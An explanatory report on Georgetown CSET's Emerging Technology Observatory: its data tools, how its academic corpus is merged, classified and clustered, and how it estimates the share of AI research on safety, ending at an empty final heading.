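# The Emerging Technology Observatory: Georgetown CSET's data tools on AI research and safety

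## What the Observatory is, who runs it and who uses it

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a free public website with data on emerging technology, mainly artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, runs it. Visitors can look up how many AI papers a country's researchers publish, which areas of science are growing fastest, which firms supply the makers of advanced chips, or which AI laws a government has passed. ETO opened in 2022, and in December 2026 it offered eight interactive tools and several downloadable datasets.

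Several of the tools draw on the Merged Academic Corpus, a database in which CSET combines records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO uses it to estimate, among many other things, how much of the world's AI research concerns safety.

According to its launch announcement, ETO was meant to supply the labour needed to make sense of data that is plentiful and often public, such as articles, patents, job postings, news and financial records. Turning these sources into an answer takes data scientists, software engineers and people who check quality, and ETO argued that even the richest organisations might not manage it. CSET already employed such people for its own research on technology and security. ETO would do the work once and let everyone else use the result.

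ETO's tools are free, but licences prevent it from publishing the corpus itself, according to its *Documentation* for the Map of Science. Outsiders can query the Map and download summaries of its contents, but they cannot recount the underlying articles from CSET's own records. ETO partly makes up for this by publishing its language and subject labels for the articles in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that is one of the corpus's sources.

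### From one map to eight tools

ETO opened on 28 September 2022 with three tools, two of which began as CSET products. One was the Map of Science, which sorts the world's research literature into clusters of related articles. CSET had released a prototype of it on 6 October 2021. The other was the Country Activity Tracker, a dashboard that compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. The third tool, the Supply Chain Explorer, was a new guide to the chip industry.

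The choice of speakers for CSET's launch event, *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*, suggests what audience CSET had in mind. Zachary Arnold, then ETO's Analytic Lead, presented the tools. He appeared with Melissa Flagg, a former Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research, and John VerWey, an adviser at a US national laboratory whose work supports export controls.

More tools followed, and ETO's blog gives the dates of most. The Research Almanac came out in May 2023, ORCA (which tracks the open-source software scientists use) in July and Scout in September. PARAT, which tracks companies' AI activity, followed in June 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, left its trial phase that December. PATHWISE, which covers the technology workforce, came out in October 2025. The newest tool, the Map of Patents, dates from 28 July 2026.

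By December 2026 ORCA and PARAT had gone, and the list stood as follows.

| Tool | What it covers | Source data |
|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents on AI, from the United States and elsewhere | The documents themselves |
| Country Activity Tracker | AI research, patents and private investment, by country | Merged Academic Corpus; patent data from The Lens, PATSTAT and 1790 Analytics; company data from Crunchbase |
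| Map of Patents | Patents from 107 patent authorities, in more than 116,000 clusters | The Lens, PATSTAT and 1790 Analytics |
| Map of Science | The world's research literature, in nearly 92,000 clusters | Merged Academic Corpus |
| PATHWISE | Job openings, workers and graduates in AI and cybersecurity, by US state and urban area | Job postings and worker profiles from the firm Lightcast; US Department of Education statistics on graduates |
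| Research Almanac | Research trends in AI, biology, cybersecurity and semiconductors | English-language articles in the Merged Academic Corpus |
| Scout | Chinese-language writing on science and technology | Chinese news and commentary |
| Supply Chain Explorer | The tools, materials, processes, countries and firms behind advanced chips | ETO's manually compiled dataset |

The Map of Science, the Research Almanac and the Country Activity Tracker all take their research data from the same corpus, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac and its counterpart for the Tracker. If the Almanac and the Tracker agree about a country's output, neither figure independently confirms the other, because a gap in the corpus would lower both. The chip data do not come from this corpus. ETO's *Our datasets* describes them as compiled by hand.

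ETO's *Documentation* for PATHWISE describes the tool's weaknesses. PATHWISE measures demand for workers by counting online job postings, and nobody knows how many of them led to a hire. The figures may leave out employers and workers without an online presence. The data on graduates also lag behind the rest. After the June 2026 update, they described 2024, while the job figures ran to April 2026.

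ETO announced the end of ORCA and PARAT on 25 March 2026 and took both offline on 11 May. In *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*, it said that its growing set of tools needed constant upkeep, and that the team wanted to spend its time building new tools and working on others such as AGORA, Scout, the Map of Science and PATHWISE. It gave no figures for cost or use, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two tools were expensive, little used or both.

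The data behind PARAT and ORCA are still free to download but are no longer updated. PARAT's company figures, which covered hundreds of firms including the whole S&P 500, were last updated on 14 October 2025, and ORCA's data on 23 September 2025. ETO has also left the code for both tools online in read-only archives. For a historian of the AI industry, this is nearly as good as the live tool, but the PARAT figures are already more than a year old, which is a long time in this industry for anyone who wants to know what AI companies are doing now.

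An older list of ETO's tools, *Our tools*, also included a glossary with English translations of over 15,000 Chinese technical terms. The glossary is missing from the December 2026 list.

CSET has started a larger project, Project ATLAS, which builds on the Map of Science. Helen Toner, CSET's head, described it in her *Letter from the Director*. CSET's data team plans to use large language models to extract information from research articles, describe the scientific landscape and spot new areas of activity early.

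### Staff and funders

Toner took over CSET from Dewey Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to the centre's announcement, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. CSET still used the word "interim" in April 2026, but its staff list now gives her title as Executive Director. It is less clear who leads ETO. Arnold was still Analytic Lead in June 2024, but CSET's *Our Team* page no longer includes him and names no head of ETO. It does list Catherine Aiken, Director of Data Science and Research, who is credited on several tools, and staff who work on ETO, such as the engineer Brian Love and the analyst Adrian Thinnyun.

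The credits for the Map of Science are the best account of how the platform came about. Murdick conceived the project. The company SciTech Strategies developed many of the algorithms and measures in the underlying data, and Ilya Rahkovsky built the first set of research clusters and an early interface. Jennifer Melot, Neha Singh and Love then wrote the first public version, with advice from Arnold. Katherine Quinn later devised the current method for clustering articles, and she and Rebecca Gelles maintain the data. ETO also thanks many others, including Toner, for testing and comments.

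At its launch, ETO acknowledged funding from the Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy for its first three tools and the wider platform. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with an interest in AI policy, before joining CSET. Later, the NobleReach Foundation helped pay for early versions of PATHWISE, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the subject classifications in the Map of Science and the Almanac, on which every count of "AI" or "AI safety" articles depends.

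### What a count of articles means

Most of what ETO publishes about research is bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting publications, authors and citations. The hard part is deciding which articles to count, because nobody can read 280 million articles and sort them by subject. For many subjects, CSET therefore uses classifiers, which are statistical models that predict whether an article belongs to a subject. They include some articles that don't belong and miss some that do.

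Precision and recall describe a classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged articles that belong to the subject, and recall is the share of articles on the subject that the classifier flags. In an invented example, 50 articles in a collection of 1,000 concern AI safety. A classifier flags 60 articles, 45 of which are about safety. It has wrongly flagged 15 articles, so its precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%. It has also missed five articles about safety, so its recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

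Anyone who reports the number of flagged articles will now say 60 where the truth is 50. The general rule is that

reported count = true count × recall ÷ precision,

and here 50 × 0.90 ÷ 0.75 gives 60. The total can even come out right when the sorting is wrong. Had the classifier flagged 50 articles and got 40 of them right, precision and recall would both be 80% and the total would be exact, with ten wrong articles in it.

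These errors distort counts most when a subject is rare. If a second collection of 1,000 articles had only 10 about safety, the same classifier with the same error rates would find 9 of them but also wrongly flag about 16 of the other 990. It would report 25 safety articles, two and a half times the true number. The first collection has five times as much safety research as the second, but the reported counts would show less than two and a half times as much. So a classifier whose error rates look acceptable can still understate the differences between countries or years when the subject is a small part of the whole.

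ETO calls the numbers "necessarily imprecise" in its Almanac documentation and asks readers to treat them as estimates, because models assign the subjects and because experts disagree about the boundaries of subjects such as AI safety.

### Who uses the data

The most visible reuse of ETO's numbers is by Our World in Data, a publisher of charts and statistics on global problems. Its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the Country Activity Tracker's yearly counts of AI publications from 2016 to 2024. The April 2026 version credits CSET, and readers who see these figures in an article or a slide may never have heard of ETO.

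Our World in Data repeats the main caveats. The models only work on articles with an English title or abstract, and many Chinese journals are missing from the sources. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a paper by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for each country. That rule is reasonable for comparing countries but causes problems in the totals, because Our World in Data calculates its regional and world figures from the country figures. Unless it corrects for the overlap, and its processing notes mention no such step, the Texas–Tokyo paper counts twice in the world total. Articles are left out of that total if the corpus has no information about their authors' countries. The world total is therefore best read as a sum of national contributions, not as a count of distinct papers.

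CSET's presentation *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024) showed health research funders how to check whether they were active in clusters that were growing fast, attracting many citations or feeding into patents. The presenters acknowledged that the Map was poorly suited to this. Publications record funders' names inconsistently, and the Map showed only the ten most frequent names in each cluster, so smaller funders would not appear. CSET pointed its audience to OpenAlex and Dimensions, a commercial database, as alternatives. In December 2025 ETO removed all funder information from the Map. Funders can still use it to see which areas are growing, but not to check whether they are active in them.

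Much of the other documented use is CSET's own. Its researchers have used the Map of Science to study work on robustness and other areas of AI safety. ETO reports in *Chart the innovation landscape* that they also used the patent clusters to trace US National Institutes of Health and Canadian research funding from grants through papers to patents. Officials may well read these policy studies, but since CSET also makes the data, they are little evidence of how far outsiders rely on it. CSET collects studies based on the Country Activity Tracker on a page called *Related Analysis*, where it asks readers to send in more.

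CSET's staff also speak directly to lawmakers. Toner testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, and Murdick argued in *Dewey Murdick's Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that comparing the United States and China means looking at several markers of leadership at once, including research, investment, talent and patents. The Country Activity Tracker counts three of those four. Senators who accepted this argument would have a reason to want such data, but that doesn't mean they would act on a particular ETO figure.

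The evidence that governments use ETO's tools comes mainly from ETO itself. ETO writes in its documentation that people in academia, industry and government consult the Map when making decisions about research planning, technology policy and national security. In December 2023 it said the Map had had thousands of users over the previous year. Both claims are plausible, and an official who checks a free dashboard before a meeting has no reason to cite it. But ETO names no agency and describes no case, and officials can consult a tool without changing their minds because of it. Showing that a tool had changed a decision would take a budget, a rule or an official's own account that gives the tool's figure as a reason. Our World in Data's chart proves that ETO's numbers circulate, but neither the chart nor ETO's general claim lets an outsider trace a government decision back to them.

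## How articles are collected, classified and grouped

Suppose two researchers post a paper called "Filtering Unsafe Prompts: 3 Methods" in November 2023 on arXiv, a free site where authors share papers before journals review them, and a journal publishes it the following year. CSET's software has to match the two versions and classify the paper by subject before ETO's charts can show it as one article about AI. For the Map of Science, the software also has to assign the paper to a cluster.

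### From five sources to one record

The Merged Academic Corpus draws on five sources: arXiv; OpenAlex; The Lens, a commercial database of papers and patents; Semantic Scholar, a large open collection of papers; and Papers with Code, a free platform for machine learning research. The corpus takes in new data every week, according to ETO's documentation, and may receive the same paper several times.

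To compare records, the software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers, spaces and web formatting from every title and abstract. The invented title becomes "FilteringUnsafePromptsMethods", so a missing colon in one database no longer matters. The software then treats two records as the same article if any of these conditions holds:

- They share at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).
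- They share one of those four, and also the year or the authors' surnames.
- They have the same year, and their combined titles and abstracts are nearly identical. The software tests this with simhash, a method that turns a text into a short code so that similar texts get similar codes. The codes may differ in at most two places.

CSET excludes records from matching if their title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times in the corpus, because they tend to be short or generic and caused many false matches. CSET chose these rules after testing several versions on pairs of records that people had already judged to be duplicates or not.

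The rules can still make mistakes. They will merge two different papers that have the same title and came out in the same year, and they will count the journal version of a preprint as a second article if it has a new title, abstract, reference list and DOI. Such errors could matter because duplicates are so common. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) reports that merging reduced 382.8 million records for an earlier version of the corpus to 237.6 million documents.

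A merged article takes the earliest year in its records, so the invented paper counts for 2023. The software also links each author to an institution and each institution to a country where it can. In the sources, 21% of articles have no named author, and 28% of the institutions have no country. The corpus doesn't group parts of an organisation together, so finding all of Google's papers means searching for "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" separately.

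### Three ways to assign a subject

For general subjects such as biology or radiochemistry, CSET compares articles with Wikipedia. Its scheme has 19 broad disciplines and 281 fields. Nine of the fields, including AI, virology and semiconductors, have finer divisions, with 102 subfields and 706 topics in all. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, explain how the comparison works. A model turns the Wikipedia page on each subject, along with the sources the page cites, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. It does the same for each article's title and abstract. The software then calculates how closely the two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

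similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

A score near 1 means the texts are very alike, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Each article receives the three disciplines and the three fields with the highest scores, even if only one of them fits. Aiken and colleagues checked that related fields, such as business and economics, had similar embeddings and that unrelated ones, such as biology and political science, did not. This check tests the scheme but provides little evidence about the accuracy of the labels on individual articles, some of which ETO admits are questionable.

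AI turns up in many disciplines, so CSET also identifies AI articles with a method that doesn't depend on discipline. Authors who post on arXiv tag their papers by subject, and arXiv's editors correct the tags. CSET trained SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, to predict these tags from titles and abstracts. It built separate classifiers for AI, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics and cybersecurity, and ran them on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract. Articles classified as computer vision, natural language processing or robotics also count as AI. In effect, this method defines AI by how people who post on arXiv tag their papers. That is sensible for computer science, but a hospital study that uses an off-the-shelf machine learning tool may differ greatly from the papers used to train the model.

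To identify research on large language models (LLMs) and on chip design and fabrication, CSET instead uses an LLM, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. CSET first prompts the model to summarize an article's title and abstract in one sentence, then to judge whether the work in the summary is relevant to LLM development, to chips or to neither. To save effort, CSET runs this procedure only on likely candidates. An article can count as LLM research only if the AI classifier has already flagged it, and as chip research only if chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science is among its top three disciplines. CSET identifies AI safety research with a separate classifier.

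For three subjects, Aiken and colleagues compared the results with labels assigned by people. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the formula from the previous section to their figures, assuming that the test's error rates hold for the whole corpus.

| Subject | Articles flagged, 2010 to 2024 | Precision | Recall | Implied true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 80% | 75% | about 542,000 |
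| LLM development | 58,764 | 88% | 100% | about 52,000 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 86% | 73% | about 1,412,000 |

By this estimate, the count for LLMs is too high and the counts for the other two fields are too low, so comparing them directly would be misleading. CSET may also miss some LLM papers despite the 100% recall in a labelled sample, because it doesn't run the prompts on papers that the AI classifier has missed.

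### How articles become clusters

The Map of Science groups articles that cite each other or use similar language. This is meant to reveal areas of research that nobody has defined in advance, whereas subject labels only help people who know what they are looking for.

CSET first builds a network in which each article is a point. Citations provide some of the links. Others come from a multilingual model that compares the articles' titles and abstracts. The Leiden algorithm then tries many ways of dividing the network and keeps the one with the highest modularity, a measure of how many more links fall inside the clusters than chance would put there. In its standard form, modularity is

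Q = Σ [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²],

where *m* is the number of links in the network, *L* the number inside a given cluster and *d* the number of link ends at that cluster's articles. The sum covers all clusters. Take six articles that form two triangles with a single link between them, seven links in all. If each triangle is a cluster, Q is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. If all six articles are in one cluster, Q is 0. The algorithm would therefore keep the triangles apart.

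Leiden involves some randomness, so one run may put an article in a different cluster from the next. ETO's documentation for the research clusters explains how CSET deals with this:

1. The software sets aside articles with too few connections. An article stays if it cites at least ten others and is more than four years old, or if it cites at least one, at least one cites it and it is more than 1,000 days old.
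2. It runs the algorithm five times and drops every link between two articles that land in the same cluster fewer than three times.
3. It runs the algorithm again on what remains.
4. It dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves each of their articles to the surviving cluster with the strongest connection to it.
5. It adds the articles from the first step to clusters in the same way.

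Grouping the articles produces about 91,000 clusters, most with hundreds of articles. On average, fewer than 1% of articles change clusters from one run to the next.

The invented paper does not affect the cluster boundaries. It was less than 1,000 days old when CSET last recalculated the clusters, in the second half of 2025, so the software added it to an existing cluster. The same is true of everything published since about spring 2023. Most research published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is therefore in clusters whose boundaries were set by older papers.

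Stable clusters may not match topics as specialists see them. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested this with review articles, which usually survey one coherent topic. On average, only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. The test used an earlier clustering method based only on citations, but it suggests that anyone studying a whole topic will probably need several clusters.

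CSET added text similarity to its clustering method in December 2025. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, a cluster could previously contain papers on very different themes just because one cited another. The new method should produce more coherent clusters, though ETO's announcement includes no measurement of the improvement.

Since April 2026, each cluster has also had a title and a one-sentence summary. ETO's *New update to the Map of Science* introduced them so that users would no longer have to work out a cluster's subject from its ID number and keywords. A Gemini model writes them from the cluster's fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers. ETO checks the results with another prompt and inspects some by hand, but a title that fits those ten papers may still describe the rest of the cluster poorly.

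### A search of the Map

ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* (2026) shows how an analyst might use these classifications and clusters. Filtering for both subjects leaves 84 clusters. Eight of them have at least 1,000 articles from the past five years and a growth rating of 90 or more, which means they grew faster over three years than at least 90% of all clusters. The fastest-growing, with a rating of 99.97, is cluster 28702, "Security and Safety of Language Models", where the invented paper would probably end up. The largest, with 5,020 recent articles, concerns privacy and security in federated learning, a way to train a shared model without pooling everyone's data.

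The figure of 84 may include clusters with no recent article that covers both AI and cybersecurity. According to ETO's documentation for the Map, a cluster passes the filter for a subject such as AI if at least 10% of its recent articles are about that subject. A cluster could therefore pass both filters with 10% of its recent articles on AI and a different 10% on cybersecurity.

Analysts also choose the thresholds for size and growth. ETO's *Hot topics in AI and bioinformatics* started with 1,449 bioinformatics clusters and kept the 14 that had at least 20% AI articles, at least 500 recent articles and a growth rating of at least 80. The stricter limits used in the cybersecurity search would have left fewer. These searches are good for finding something to read, but the final number of clusters means little by itself.

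In the most informative trial of the clusters with human experts, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024, *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*) showed 17 fast-growing AI clusters to six people who knew the US Defense Department's work on AI. A cluster on detecting forged images surprised the experts, who thought it might matter for national security. They also noticed that large language models were missing from the list, and had to read papers' titles and abstracts to understand what the clusters were about. Participants with large professional networks for spotting new technology found the method less useful. The trial used the older clusters, which had no titles of their own, so today's Map might do better.

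### Predicting growth

The Map also marks clusters that CSET expects to show "extreme growth", meaning that their share of the world's articles will increase by at least 8% a year over three years, or about 26% in total. Because the measure is a share, a cluster doesn't qualify merely because scientists everywhere are publishing more.

The original model used four measures, each adjusted to a common scale:

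score = 0.473 × youth of the articles + 0.292 × recency of the cluster's peak year + 0.113 × articles in leading journals and conferences + 0.1 × recency of citations.

Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the model on three past periods. They divided correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases, and got an average of 0.17. Precision, the share of flagged clusters that were correct, leaves out the missed cases, so it must have averaged at least 17% in those tests. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that in use, only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to show extreme growth. According to the same post, just under 9% of all clusters in its data did so, which means the model may have done little better than picking clusters at random.

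ETO has since replaced it with a neural network that uses 141 measures, including past publication counts, the number of preprints and collaboration between countries. CSET trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, with forecasts starting in each year from 2015 to 2022. ETO reports large gains in accuracy. But the test clusters come from the same years as the training clusters, so the test doesn't measure how well the network predicts a period outside its training data. CSET also drew the clusters in 2025, so the cluster boundaries used in a "forecast" for 2015 already reflect later research. The July 2026 forecasts, which cover 2026 to 2028, will be a better test.

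### The same method for patents

The Map of Patents applies the method to patent families. A family contains all the patent documents from any country that cover the same invention. CSET combined 130 million documents into 70 million families before sorting the families into clusters.

Besides citations and text, CSET compares the descriptions of the classification codes that patent offices assign. These help because examiners choose the codes, whereas applicants have reasons to word their patents strategically, to protect a claim or hide information from a competitor. The software also handles weak connections differently. It doesn't set any families aside at the start, and it keeps a link if the two families share a cluster in at least two of five runs instead of three.

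According to ETO's documentation, the Map of Patents includes applications that patent offices have not granted and may never grant. But its growth rating counts only granted patents, and grants can take years. A technology that companies have just begun to patent heavily may therefore look large on the Map before it appears to be growing.

### What the corpus leaves out

In the corpus, 51% of articles have no abstract. About 68% have an English title but only 41% have an English abstract, so for at least 27% of articles, a classifier that needs English can use only the title. A title as specific as "Filtering Unsafe Prompts" is enough to classify a paper, but a vaguer one is not.

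Recent figures are incomplete because the sources take time to add new publications. ETO's rule of thumb is to distrust the latest two years, which in December 2026 means 2025 and 2026. A decline at the end of a chart may disappear as more records are added. Companies and armed forces also keep much of their research private, so it never appears in the data.

The biggest geographical gap is in research from China. CSET used to have much better data. Its *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET had deliberately included the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major database of Chinese-language scholarship. China's internet regulator announced a security review of CNKI in June 2022, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. In March 2023, CNKI told foreign subscribers that several databases would be unavailable from 1 April, as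 Han reported in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. CSET confirmed that the change had affected its access. The Wall Street Journal had reported that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, were part of the reason for the restrictions.

Losing CNKI seems to have had a large effect on the corpus. Chinese-language works made up about 14% of the documents in Rahkovsky and colleagues' version. Today the most common title language after English is Japanese, at 5%, so Chinese titles make up no more than that. CSET has changed other sources too, so the loss of CNKI may not explain the whole drop. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that most CNKI articles had English titles and abstracts, so CSET could have classified many of them if it still had the records, even though its classifiers need English. ETO's figures therefore probably understate China's research output, though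 the corpus alone doesn't show by how much.

Comparing clusters over time is also risky. The Map had 126,915 clusters in 2021, about 87,000 in 2024 and nearly 92,000 after the method changed in December 2025. These differences reflect changes in data and method, so they don't show whether science has become more or less varied. Clusters from one version don't correspond to those in the next. Within a version, new articles join existing clusters, but no cluster can split, merge or disappear. A user can therefore see that "Security and Safety of Language Models" is growing, but not when it emerged as a separate area or which older areas it came from.

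### What outsiders can check

CSET publishes its code for matching duplicates, but not the corpus. Outside researchers can best check its work using the Emerging Technology Overlay, a set of labels that covers every work in OpenAlex and that ETO updates monthly. A researcher could take 200 works that CSET labels as AI, read the abstracts and estimate the classifier's precision. Estimating recall would take more work, because the AI papers CSET has missed are scattered among millions of others. The researcher could also combine the labels with OpenAlex's data on authors' institutions, count a country's AI papers and compare the total with ETO's.

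In the Overlay, "false" means that a classifier rejected the article, while an empty cell means that CSET never ran the classifier on it, for example because it had no English title or abstract. A count that treats empty cells as "false" will therefore include unassessed articles among those about other subjects.

In July 2026 ETO also released a public dataset of its research and patent clusters. It gives each research cluster's title, summary, size, main countries and institutions, and leading papers with their OpenAlex identifiers. Outsiders can now read those papers and judge whether they belong together and whether the title fits. The dataset doesn't contain the full network of links between articles, which outsiders would need to find out whether a different method would have produced different clusters.

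## How much AI research is about safety

By ETO's count, about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2023 was about safety, and its latest data imply about 3%. Both figures depend on a broad definition of safety and on a classifier that ETO has tested only on a small sample. Counts of papers at leading conferences use narrower definitions, and they start well below ETO's figure and end well above it.

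### What ETO counts as safety

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety and no central journal for it, so ETO wrote its own definition with CSET's analysts. ETO counts an article as safety research if its main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended job in real use with minimal adverse side effects. A system that does well in the laboratory can fail in real use, where the data look different or people try to trick it.

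Developers often don't state what they intend. In those cases, ETO assumes they don't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as a self-driving car that kills people or a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race. Research on bias therefore counts as safety research.

| Usually counts | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Making systems robust to malicious or unfamiliar inputs | Making systems more accurate or efficient in general |
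| Reducing unwanted bias in a system or its training data | Most work on protecting privacy in machine learning |
| Methods for making a system follow utilitarian values | Arguments that utilitarianism is better than other ethical theories |
| Monitoring, controlling and testing systems in use | Using AI to prevent crime or detect cyber intrusions |
| Explaining how a system reaches its outputs | Research agendas and studies of the safety field itself |
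| Training for developers and users | Public policy research |

ETO leaves out most policy research because such research usually aims to change developers' incentives rather than show how to build or deploy a safe system. To be counted, research must also address harm that follows directly from what a system does. An article about how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments wouldn't count, although some readers would call that a safety question.

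CSET had earlier searched for safety research by keyword. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* took its search terms from overviews of the field but had to leave out "distributional shift", which means a difference between training data and real data. This is a central problem in robustness, but researchers use the term throughout machine learning. A classifier can consider such a term together with the rest of the abstract.

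### How the classifier learned the definition

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them using the same written definition, and their labels matched ETO's 75% of the time, according to ETO's documentation.

For more training data, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 rules for guessing whether an article was about safety. Most of the rules checked for particular words, text patterns or dates, and 14 used groups of similarly worded articles. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. It combined the rules' results into provisional labels and used them to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. ETO then used the model to classify all the English-language articles that CSET's AI classifier had flagged.

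ETO tested the model on labelled articles it had held back. Of the articles the model flagged, 73.1% were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). ETO also published a score that averages the model's performance on safety and non-safety articles. Together, the three numbers imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the model's labels matched the staff's about 85% of the time. That is more often than the labels of the staff's own CSET colleagues did, though on a different set of articles, so the definition of safety research may be a bigger source of doubt than the model's errors.

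ETO drew part of the test sample from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety research was far more common in it than in the whole corpus. If the same share of non-safety papers were wrongly flagged across the corpus, precision would be much lower.

The model seems to wrongly flag fewer articles outside the test. The test results imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety articles, but it can't be doing that across the corpus, because it flags only about 3% of all AI articles. Presumably a paper from a safety workshop that turns out to be about something else is harder to reject than a paper on forecasting crop yields. Even so, the estimated share of safety research depends heavily on the remaining error rate. If the model wrongly flags one in 200 non-safety articles and still finds 79.8% of the safety articles, the true share is about 3.1%. If it wrongly flags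 one in 50, the true share is about 1.3%. ETO could narrow this range by checking a random sample of flagged articles from the whole corpus, but its documentation reports no such check.

The model may also be out of date. ETO introduced it in May 2023 and doesn't list retraining among the major changes since then. If the model is still the original one, it was trained on papers that mostly predate the surge in chatbot research, and it may miss newer safety topics that have their own vocabulary.

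### Three rounds of results

ETO publishes its results in the Research Almanac, which counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Like the Country Activity Tracker, it counts an article once for each country where an author's institution is located, even if the author has since moved. According to ETO, articles with no information about institutions count towards the worldwide total but not towards any country's.

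ETO has analysed three overlapping periods. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) covers the first, and *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) covers the second. The Almanac's current page on safety covers the third, with figures for each country but no worldwide total.

| Publication years | Safety articles | Share of AI articles | With US authors | With Chinese authors | US share of top-cited articles |
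|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | about 3% (implied) | 21% (11,829) | 12% (6,772) | 30% |

The implied figures in the last row are calculated from ETO's numbers, not published by ETO. If 11,829 safety articles are 21% of the safety total, that total is about 56,000. ETO's page on AI as a whole lists 261,681 US articles (14% of the total) and 459,932 Chinese ones (25%), which implies a worldwide total between 1.8 and 1.9 million. Safety therefore makes up about 3% of AI articles, or between 2.9% and 3.2% allowing for rounding.

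Dividing each country's safety articles by its AI articles gives 4.5% for the United States, 3.9% for Germany, 3.2% for Britain, 1.5% for China and 1.2% for India. China publishes far more AI research than the United States but just over half as much safety research.

The increase from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the number of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 at about 1.2 million, and the 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that. The 2% figure also combines six years in which safety's share nearly doubled, since yearly output of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 while that of AI articles grew by 121%.

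The fall in the US share, from 40% to 21%, calls for even more caution, because ETO must have revised the underlying data between the second and third rounds. In the second round, 30% of 45,000 articles had US authors, or about 13,500. In the third, only 11,829 did. The number should have risen, because the third round dropped 2018 and added 2024, and US safety output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Rounding can't explain the drop, since even 29.5% of 42,500 is more than 12,500.

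In October 2025, ETO made two changes that could have had this effect: it updated the corpus's sources and the software that identifies authors' institutions. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the new figures use more accurate data on authors' affiliations. Some of the decline is surely real, since China's yearly output of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and India's by 1,481%, from a small base. But 40%, 30% and 21% don't reliably show a trend unless ETO recalculates the earlier periods with the new data.

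Missing information about authors' countries may also distort the comparison. The nine countries in the top ten for both AI and safety account for up to 67% of AI articles but at most 54% of safety articles. The more likely explanation is that safety articles lack this information more often, though smaller countries might instead do more safety research. If missing information explains the gap, both the 21% and the 4.5% for the United States are too low.

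### Narrower counts at conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. In a separate count of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Silva's ten conferences include these three, so the two counts overlap heavily and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

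Both use a much narrower definition than ETO's. Silva counts research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems in the face of dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva puts bias in a separate ethics class and most work on robustness in narrow systems in a reliability class.

Silva's comparison with an earlier study shows how much the definition matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety that, like ETO's, included robustness. Silva's method also classified 1,882 of the papers they labelled as safety, and put only 27% of them in safety, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics.

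The narrower definition gives a higher percentage than ETO's 3% mainly because the conferences are a small and unusual part of AI research. ETO's total includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, for example, few of which would be submitted to NeurIPS. The figures also cover different periods. Silva's share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, while ETO's latest figure is an average over six years ending in 2024.

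Across Silva's six years combined, safety makes up 3.1% of the papers, almost exactly the share in ETO's latest data. The match is a coincidence, because Silva applies a narrow definition of safety to elite conferences, while ETO applies a broad one to nearly all AI papers in English.

### Objections to the count

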